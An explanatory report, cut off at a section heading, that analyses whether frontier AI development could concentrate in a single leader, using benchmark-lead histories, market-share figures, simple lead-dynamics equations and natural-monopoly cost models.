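# Forces that could turn a few leading AI developers into one

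## What would it mean for one AI leader to dominate?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Few companies can afford to build them. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest, followed by Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers. Economists call a market with only a few important suppliers an oligopoly, and this one could in principle shrink until only one company, government project or country remained at the frontier. How likely that is depends a good deal on the definition of dominance, which can mean having the best model, most of the market, or power that nobody else can check.

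### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on 17 November in the Intelligence Index, which is run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis and combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) found slightly stronger than Carbon.

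Meta and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, also train their own models. Both released new ones in the same July week as OpenAI (Euronews (2026), *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week*). The finance writer Igor Pejic thinks neither company matters much to customers (Pejic (2026), *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*). In China, the main developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

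The table shows one strong model from each developer as of mid-June 2026, scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores come from a dataset by the research group Epoch AI, whose index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. They are older than the November ranking but put all nine developers on one scale.

| Developer | Country | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
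| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

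### How developers train, run and sell a model

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a developer has the model predict what comes next in a text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the result as a foundation model, which the developer or a customer can adapt to particular jobs with further training. All of this takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres.

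Running the finished model takes compute too. Each request occupies chips until the model finishes responding, so developers usually charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens sent to GPT-6.2 Astra and $40 per million tokens it produces. Consumers either use models for free or pay, mostly by subscription. Businesses connect their own software to the model directly or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing over the internet. Google therefore sells models made by its competitors. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that around 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business products.

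Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic paid $433 million for compute and the infrastructure around it in 2023, and almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock market filing as showing roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute in future. Costs this large are one reason to wonder whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more could.

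### The best model, the biggest market, and power without a check

Having the best model is the easiest kind of lead to lose, and no developer has kept it for long since OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. It can also be hard to tell which model is best. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Lee found the order reversed in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167 and Astra 164 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these successors to the two models hold the top two places on the ECI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of work in eleven fields, from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering (2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

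Small leads are also within measurement error. Epoch's error range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 158 to 170, nearly as wide as the gap between the top and bottom scores in the table above. The size of a lead also depends on which tests are used. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, mostly around tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12.

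A developer's market share can be a poor guide to the quality of its models for years. Korinek and Vipra's figures show that OpenAI's models, including those sold by Microsoft, took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. By September 2024, Google had almost matched OpenAI on quality, and in a blind comparison people could be expected to prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 52% of the time. OpenAI still had far more users. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and Pejic reports that it made $17 billion that quarter to OpenAI's $10 billion.

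The current market leader depends on what one counts. Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on direct connections to language models, according to a figure Pejic takes from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so the figure deserves some caution. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports an August survey that asked companies which platform they mainly use to build AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Of the 162 companies that named one, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. ChatGPT still leads among consumers. Pejic nonetheless expects the competition to come down to Anthropic and Google, leaving out the maker of the second-ranked model, because the forecast rests largely on which companies can raise and earn money.

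A market tips when it reaches a point after which it moves towards one supplier without further outside cause. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD group of mostly rich countries, lists tipping as a risk for AI applications, where users may find it hard to leave a product they have built their work around. It describes model development as an oligopoly in which developers compete heavily for the lead. By its count, the number of developers offering the best available performance at one or more price levels rose from two to eight in three years.

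A dominant pole is a single company, project or state so far ahead in AI that no rival, and no plausible group of rivals, can check it. A company can have a high score or a large market share and still be checked by competitors that offer its customers an alternative, by its own government through law, or by other states with comparable AI. Korinek and Vipra outline how a dominant pole might arise from ordinary market success. If AI could do any mental work that a person can do, the market for models would be the entire economy, and whoever controlled the models would gain political and social power along with the income. In 2024 they called this scenario speculative but worth preparing for.

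An AI company is not dominant, whatever its model's score, if a government can take its best product off the market. Events in June 2026 showed how far the leading companies were from dominance. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which shared the top of the ECI with GPT-5.5 Pro, when a US government directive led it to suspend access to the model, ProPakistani reported.

### Companies and countries

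A country can be well ahead while its companies compete hard with one another. In the June scores, the two leading American developers were 0.3 points apart, and the highest Chinese model in the table was 8 points behind them. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The revenue gap is wider. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the American lead is mostly the lead of those two companies, and all four Chinese models in the table scored above xAI's.

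The difference between corporate and national dominance matters because competition within a country protects some people and not others. Two rival American labs may undercut each other's prices and hire away each other's researchers. That is good for customers everywhere, but it gives little security to a state that fears American power and has no comparable AI of its own. A Chinese developer that caught up would end American dominance even if only one American lab were left. Corporate and national dominance would become the same thing if a government merged its country's labs. Writers on AI risk call the most extreme national lead a "decisive strategic advantage".

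### A simple equation for a lead

Two opposing forces decide whether a lead grows. Self-reinforcement is any process by which being ahead makes a developer pull further ahead, for example when a better model earns more revenue and the revenue buys compute for the next one. Catch-up is any process by which followers close a gap more cheaply or quickly than the leader opened it, for example when they copy a method that the leader had to discover by trial and error. Write G for the lead in index points, a for the yearly strength of self-reinforcement and c for the yearly strength of catch-up. Then:

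**rate of change of G = (a − c) × G + chance shocks**

Without the shocks, a lead that starts at G₀ stands at G₀ × e^((a − c)t) after t years, where e is about 2.718. If a = 0.5 and c = 0.8, a lead of 8 points, roughly the American lead over China in June, falls to about 5.9 points in a year and halves every 2.3 years. If the two values are swapped, it grows to about 10.8 points in a year and doubles every 2.3 years. These values of a and c are illustrative, not measured. Which of the two is larger matters most, and later sections cover what raises each one.

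A developer can also have advantages that do not come from being ahead. Google has its own chips, its own cloud and a search engine through which to offer its models, and would have them even if its models were second best. Suppose assets like these add 3 points a year to a developer's lead, while catch-up exceeds self-reinforcement by 0.3 points a year for each point of lead. The lead then settles at 10 points, where the yearly gain of 3 equals the yearly loss of 0.3 × 10. Such a developer could stay in front for a long time without the market ever tipping, but would lose its lead if the assets lost their value.

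A leader can also pull away in points while its lead in months stays the same. At the present pace, a follower seven months behind is 8 points behind, but if the frontier moved twice as fast, the same seven months would be 16 points. The gap in points may matter more for questions of power, since it comes closer to measuring what one side's AI can do that the other's cannot.

### Why the leader can change, or its rivals vanish

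Shocks are events that change the lead but aren't caused by it, such as a new training method, a failed training run, or the departure of a research team. They can be large compared with the slow effect of self-reinforcement. If a exceeds c by 0.3, a one-point lead grows by about a third of a point in a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points above OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, and an improvement of that size by a rival would reverse the one-point lead, after which self-reinforcement would favor the rival.

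Suppose the shocks are random, with a typical size of 5 points over a year, and a stays 0.3 above c. A developer that starts 1 point ahead then has about a 44% chance of eventually falling behind for good, while one that starts 8 points ahead has about an 11% chance. So when self-reinforcement is the stronger force, one developer will eventually pull far ahead, but a narrow early lead is a poor predictor of which one.

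Real shocks have been big enough to affect which AI developers lead. Korinek and Vipra recount that Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, yet the rise of those models took both of Google's AI labs by surprise. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model among the top three in a widely used ranking.

Mergers can also widen the lead, in a way the equation does not cover. G measures the distance to the next developer, so it jumps when a merger removes that developer. If OpenAI and Anthropic had come under one owner in June 2026, the lead over the next company in the table would have grown from 0.3 points to 6.2, or about five months of progress, even though no model had improved and no follower had become slower at catching up. A buyer does not always need to acquire the whole company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired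 the co-founders and most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology, which Korinek and Vipra class as an acquisition by proxy.

A government can remove a competitor just as abruptly by merging labs, closing one or restricting what it may sell. While Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 lasted, no competitor's model on the market scored within 3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's scale, even though Anthropic still had Fable 5 and the people who had built it.

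## Has any lead lasted since GPT-4?

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for almost a year after its release in March 2023. As of June 2026, no later model had stayed on top for even four months. The common conclusion that nobody in AI can stay ahead for long fits models better than companies. OpenAI often replaced its own leading model with a newer one, and it had the top model on about 80% of the days between the end of GPT-4's lead and June 2026.

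### How long each model stayed on top

Epoch AI identified each model, starting with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, that scored above every earlier model, and counted the days until the next one appeared. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 84.

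The ECI has to compare models that took different tests. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Each model has a capability, C. The score to expect follows an S-shaped curve:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, using every result it has, and requires at least four benchmarks per model. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete.

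Some leads ended by tiny margins. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, so Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead with 126.5 points to 126.2. Epoch expects that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. Scores also shift whenever Epoch adds models or benchmarks and refits the index. At the time of the study, GPT-5.5 Pro was still just ahead of Claude Fable 5, so its lead had no end date. In the scores of 1 September 2026, Fable 5 is ahead by 162.5 to 161.7. By those scores, GPT-5.5 Pro lost the lead on 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out.

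Shorter stays at the top don't necessarily mean closer competition. For the last six months of GPT-4's lead, the best rival model in the September list was about 5 points behind. The frontier was then advancing by 6 points a year, so that gap equaled ten months of progress. At the later pace of 14 points a year, the same gap equals a little over four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* offers two readings of Epoch's chart, that GPT-4 was an outlier or that competition has become much fiercer. Faster progress would shorten the stays even if neither were true.

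### The same record by company

The Decoder also writes that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The September scores also show 17 changes, but eight of them replaced one OpenAI model with another, and only nine moved the lead to a different company. The table starts on the day GPT-4 lost the lead and combines consecutive leading models from the same developer into a single period.

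| Company in front | From | Until | Days | Largest lead over a rival's model (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 40 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 72 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 84 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 25 Mar 2025 | 194 | 7.5 |
| Google | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 | 3.4 |
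| Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 9 Jun 2026 | 180 | 5.8 |
| Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | still ahead on 1 Sep 2026 | 84 so far | 0.8 |

OpenAI led on 662 of the 831 days from 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026, Anthropic on 124 and Google on 45. These figures date Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025, as Epoch's 98 days for o1 imply. The September list has 31 March, which would give OpenAI six more days. OpenAI's runs of 216 and 180 days each spanned four successive OpenAI models. The later run came closest to ending on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored slightly higher.

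On the ECI, OpenAI regained the lead every time a rival took it before June 2026. Google's turn in front lasted 23 days, and OpenAI then led through the whole winter and the spring of 2026. This record is a good deal steadier than the usual picture. That spring, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described an industry whose leader changes every few months, with OpenAI giving way to Google in the autumn and Google to Anthropic by spring. Axios was partly describing revenue and investor mood, which can move separately from model quality.

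But OpenAI's leads were mostly small. In eight of the nine times the lead changed companies, Epoch's error ranges for the old and new leaders overlap. The exception was in September 2024, when o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points. Several of OpenAI's top scores also came from its Pro models, which it sells alongside the standard ones. Without the Pro models, the same company would have led on every day, but some leads would almost vanish. In July 2025, for example, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of OpenAI's o3.

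The choice of index matters too. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the Artificial Analysis scores as of 7 June 2026, two days before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was already first with 61.4, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 60.2, and the top ten did not include GPT-5.5 Pro. On the ECI, by contrast, GPT-5.5 was about a point ahead of Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro was 4 points ahead. So OpenAI's last long run may have ended a little earlier, depending on which models and tests are included.

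OpenAI and Anthropic have each held the lead since the summer. GPT-6 Astra took the ECI lead in September, and Artificial Analysis (2026) separately found that it matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% lower cost per task. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first.

### Who fell back and who rose

Meta's fall was the steepest. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 came within about a point of the leading model. Its next major release, Llama 4, followed in April 2025, and the better of the two versions was almost 12 points behind, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace. A year later, Muse Spark cut the gap to 6 points, but Muse Spark 1.2 was about 7 points behind when it appeared in August 2026.

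xAI came closer to the top than Meta and also slipped. Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best model in July 2025. By April 2026 the gap was more than 9 points for Grok 4.3 Beta, which scored lower than xAI's own model from February. Grok 4.6 narrowed it to about 6 in August.

Anthropic lost the top place on 12 September 2024 and did not regain it for 635 days. From May 2025 until Fable 5, each new version of Claude Opus, then its largest model, came out between 1 and 4 points behind the leader. If falling behind had made the next model much harder to build, Anthropic should have fallen further behind over those 635 days.

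The group of developers near the top has not shrunk since 2024, though its members have changed. The group here includes any developer whose best model was within six months of the leader, which means 3 points at the pace of 2024 and 7 points at the pace since. On the September scores, it had five members at the start of September 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. A year later there were again five, with xAI and Alibaba in place of Meta and Mistral. By the same point in 2026, Moonshot had joined to make six, and DeepSeek and Meta were just outside. The count is probably a little generous to developers of open-weight models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that they tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than others do, which would make them look closer to the leader than they are.

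### Why eight developers at the OECD's frontier are not eight contenders

The number of developers on what the OECD calls the "AI Economic Frontier" rose from two to eight in three years. A developer can reach this frontier with an excellent cheap model as well as with the most capable one. Developers usually stay on it for only a few months before someone offers better performance for the money.

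Many more companies below the top developers now compete for customers. The OECD counted nine developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. A single firm with market power would have had little reason to let prices fall that far.

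These figures are good evidence that customers have choices, but weaker evidence about the race for the most capable model, in which only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led on the ECI since March 2023. Someone who needs the strongest available system gains little from a cheap model that scores 15 points lower. The OECD itself expects the structural risks to competition to intensify, because a few companies hold most of the chips, data and skilled people, and some of them own both the cloud platforms and the models that run on them.

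### What the record would look like if leads fed themselves

The equation for a lead in the previous section can be used to test the argument from turnover. If being ahead strongly helps a developer pull further ahead, OpenAI's lead over its best rival should have grown quickly from year to year. If it helps only weakly, the lead should have grown slowly, and chance events should often have hidden the trend. If catching up has a stronger effect than being ahead, leads should have kept shrinking back towards zero, or towards whatever level OpenAI's other assets could support.

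Averaging the lead over every day in a period is better than measuring it on a single day, because developers release models at different times and a rival looks furthest behind just before its next release. OpenAI was 7.5 points ahead when o1 came out in December 2024, but 98 days later Google was 2 points ahead. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI led by 5.8 points, and 47 days later Anthropic was in front. The average should count OpenAI's lead as negative on days when it was behind.

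On the September scores, OpenAI's average lead over the best model from any rival was 1.4 points in 2024 (from 29 February), 2.0 points in 2025 and 1.9 points in the first eight months of 2026. If self-reinforcement had exceeded catch-up by 1 a year, leads would have grown 2.7-fold annually, and the 1.4 points of 2024 would have become about 3.5 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. The actual leads were much smaller. With an excess of only 0.3 a year, the lead would have grown to 1.8 and then 2.3 points, which is too close to the actual figures to rule out. Most of the individual scores could be wrong by 2 points or more.

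So the record is evidence against strong self-reinforcement, but it isn't enough to distinguish weak self-reinforcement from none. Even weak self-reinforcement would matter over a long enough time. With an excess of 0.3 a year, a 2-point lead grows to about 9 points in five years, unless shocks interrupt it.

A rough way to check whether leading helped OpenAI stay at the top for so long is to compare how often it produced the next leading model when it was ahead and when it was behind. It did so 8 times out of 13 when it was ahead and 4 times out of 4 when a rival was. If the lead were self-reinforcing, the first rate should have been higher, not lower. But 17 cases are very few, and a result this lopsided would turn up about one time in five even if it made no difference who was ahead. The pattern may also arise because a developer that has just lost the lead hurries to release what it has.

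The better explanation is probably that OpenAI had lasting advantages that did not depend on being ahead in any particular month, such as its researchers, its money or its habit of releasing models often. These advantages may have weakened, as OpenAI has been slightly behind on average since 9 June.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

All of these counts run from release dates, but developers have a model for some time before they release it. The clearest case is o3, which Epoch's dataset gives a publication date of 20 December 2024, almost four months before OpenAI released the version that took the lead. OpenAI had therefore already announced o3 when Google led for 22 days in the spring of 2025. Dating o3 from its announcement would join two of OpenAI's runs into one of 432 days, longer than GPT-4's. That would be unfair to Google, which must also have had Gemini 2.5 Pro for a while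 before releasing it, and the announced o3 may have differed from the one customers got. Still, the example shows that some of the turnover in the public record comes from the timing of releases.

The gap between public and private models remained at the end of 2026. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a chart of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI had published its own chart in November. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own measure of general capability. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November. If both leaders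 have better models that they haven't released, those models may be as close in capability as their public ones, or one company's may be well ahead.

Outsiders have few ways to tell whether a lead has lasted. Independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Even the public Fable 5 was hard to score. In tests before the launch, its safeguards blocked roughly 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, and testers had to choose between counting those as failures and passing them to the older Opus 4.8. That choice could easily matter when the top two models are less than a point apart.

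Leading developers also keep some of what they know secret because it would help their rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. If that is right, some of Anthropic's lead is in methods that rankings of released models cannot measure.

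Selective release could also turn a private lead into a commercial one. Anthropic released its Mythos models to a chosen group of companies for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD cites this as an example of how early partnerships with important firms can make it harder for those firms to switch developers and give the developer an undue competitive advantage. Such an advantage would show up in the ECI only much later, if at all.

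### How far past turnover can predict the future

The lead can keep changing hands while the number of leading developers shrinks. Three companies could take turns in front for years as the cost of the next model rose, until one could no longer pay. The remaining two could go on taking turns until one failed or bought the other. The number of developers close behind the leader would be a better guide to this than tracking who is first, which would give no warning. That number has held steady so far, at five or six.

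The other problem is that people did most of the research behind these models. A better model in 2024 could bring in customers and money, but it could do little of the work of designing its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have begun to automate more of that work. If a leader's models make its research much faster than its rivals', self-reinforcement could become far stronger than in any year Epoch's data cover.

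## Does the cost of computing power leave room for only one leader?

Frontier AI has the kind of costs that make economists suspect a natural monopoly. A developer spends billions before it has a model to sell and then serves each customer for comparatively little, so the firm with the most customers can have the lowest cost per customer. Based on figures for 2026, these costs seem to leave room for perhaps two to six developers. Only one would remain if extra spending produced unusually large gains in quality.

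### When one supplier is cheaper than two

Economists define a natural monopoly by its costs, so a market can be one even while several firms compete in it. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive if dividing that quantity between two firms, in amounts Q1 and Q2, always costs more:

**C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)**

In the simplest example, each firm pays a fixed cost F however much it produces, plus a constant cost c for each unit. One firm spends F + cQ to produce Q units, while two firms spend 2F + cQ to produce the same total. So when the cost of each additional unit is constant, even a tiny fixed cost makes a market a natural monopoly.

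Unit costs are not always constant. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. While the factory has spare capacity, building a second one is a waste. Once it reaches capacity, a newcomer may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. Airlines and power plants also look like natural monopolies in theory, but both industries support several competing firms.

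### The argument that AI fits the definition

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that the costs of machine learning can favour a single supplier, and he developed the argument with Ganesh Sitaraman two years later. As Goldstein and Salib summarise it, a developer pays for training once and then pays a little for each query, so the average cost of a query falls as the number of queries grows. A single supplier can spread the training cost over every query in the market. Korinek and Vipra also find significant economies of scale and economies of scope, which are savings from using the same resources for several products. They think both may push the market towards concentration.

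Price competition can make the problem worse. If two firms sell nearly identical products, each gains by undercutting the other until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it in September 2024, when observers were noting that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Under pure Bertrand competition, even a modest fixed cost would eventually drive every firm but one out of business.

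By 2026, prices left more room to pay for research. Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). On that measure, which leaves out stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations, its revenue covered its research as well as the cost of serving customers. Competition was pushing prices down, but not nearly enough to wipe out the money for research. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, or roughly 4% of sales.

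### Why Goldstein and Salib disagree

Goldstein and Salib argue that the fixed cost matters only relative to the size of the market. They take a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5, add about $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users, and compare the total with the more than $13 billion OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. A cost of $1 billion would hardly keep rivals out of a market that large.

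On these figures, AI could still technically be a natural monopoly, because one firm could serve everyone for $6 billion, while two would need $7 billion. But a second supplier would add only about 17% to the costs customers pay, and competition could easily save them more than that.

Training costs also fall quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million on GPT-4, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for a little over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now use DeepSeek's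 method.

This is a good argument about the AI market in general, but it is weaker for the frontier, because a developer that wants to stay ahead spends its savings on a stronger model.

Goldstein and Salib's remaining argument is that performance rises slowly with compute. The relationship is a power law, and they write that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute. If it takes a thousandfold increase, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79% of the leader's performance.

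The answer depends on whether customers would pay 79% as much for a slightly weaker model. They might for a short question, but small differences add up over a long task. An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without an error in 37% of attempts, compared with 13% for one that gets each step right 98% of the time. As developers sell more long tasks and fewer short answers, being slightly behind could lose them more revenue.

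### Most of the fixed cost is research

The debate has mostly focused on the cost of a single training run, which is a small part of the cost of staying at the frontier. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, 机器之心 reports. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. Assuming it runs at 40% of that speed in practice, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 70 million chip-hours. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to finish the run in two and a half days. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $210 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

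Developers spend the rest on research and on serving customers. The difference matters for the natural monopoly argument because the cost of serving grows with the number of customers, while a developer has to run the same experiments whether it has a thousand users or a billion. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs.

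The fixed cost of competing at the frontier is therefore much higher than Goldstein and Salib's $1 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it again devotes half to research, its research compute will cost $25 billion that year, not counting salaries.

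Anthropic's split is harder to work out from its public accounts. Its filing shows that it spent 58% of third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Anthropic has proposed that frontier labs publish how they allocate compute, as one of three measures of the pace of AI development. Economists would need the same allocation figures to say how large the fixed cost is.

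### How many firms could pay for it?

A standard model of competition, named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, turns these costs into a number of firms. Each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. Suppose that customers spend a total of S, whatever the price, and that n identical firms share the market. Each then takes in S/n. Competition leaves a gross margin of 1/n, the part of revenue that remains after the cost of serving customers, so each firm has S/n² left for its fixed cost. New firms enter until that sum only just covers F:

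**n ≈ √(S/F)**

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, so $100 billion is a reasonable round figure for S. With a fixed cost of $1 billion, the market supports ten firms. With $25 billion it supports two, each taking in $50 billion and spending half of it on research. Much of the disagreement about natural monopoly in AI is over which of these costs to use in the formula.

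By the same formula, spending has to quadruple for the number of firms the market can support to double. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. If fixed costs had not changed, that growth alone would have nearly doubled the number of firms the market could support.

In the model, every firm has to cover its costs with what it earns from AI. But Google and Meta can pay for research with money from advertising, and OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money from investors who expect a far larger market. That helps explain how at least five American companies could pay for frontier research in 2025, when the market was less than a third of its August 2026 size. Such funding can last for years, but it depends on other businesses staying profitable and investors staying patient.

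### When firms choose how much to spend

So far F has been a given, like the price of a factory. In the 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton studied industries in which firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising. These costs are sunk, because a firm that leaves the market can't recover them, and endogenous, because competition determines how much each firm spends. When the market grows, a better product wins more sales, so every firm spends more on quality. F therefore grows along with S, and a market ten times as large may have no more firms.

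A simple version of Sutton's model assumes that the fixed cost rises by β% when a firm improves its product's quality by 1%. Once the market is large, the number of firms follows from β alone:

**n + 1/n = 2 + β/2**

The size of the market does not appear in this equation at all.

| β | Extra spending needed to double quality | Number of firms (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.6 |
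| 5 | 32 times | 4.3 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 6.9 |

The power law that Goldstein and Salib rely on gives their conclusion some support here. If doubling performance takes a thousand times the compute, β is about 10 and there is room for six firms, however large the market becomes, because outspending the others would raise performance too little to be worthwhile. But quality in Sutton's model means what customers will pay for, which may rise faster than performance. If their willingness to pay rose with the fifth power of performance, β would be only 2 and there would be room for two firms.

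The number of firms falls below two only if β is less than 1, which means that doubling the budget more than doubles the value of the product. Compute costs alone are unlikely to make this true, though AI that greatly speeds up research might.

Spending at the leading labs behaves as Sutton's theory predicts. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, so spending has grown at broadly the same pace as the market. Part of the growth in spending comes from serving more customers. But OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2025 while the share used for research fell from more than half to about half, so its research compute must have at least doubled.

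Both models also predict that in a market of n firms, each will spend 1/n of its revenue on its fixed cost. If Anthropic devotes half of its compute spending to research, as OpenAI did in 2025, its research compute comes to 29% of its third-quarter revenue, about what the models predict for three firms. Adding researchers' pay would raise that share and lower the number of firms it implies. In 2025, OpenAI's research compute cost around $8 billion, or 60% of its revenue. No market of two or more equal firms could support that for long, so the spending made sense only as a bet on growth.

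### Which developers have the most compute

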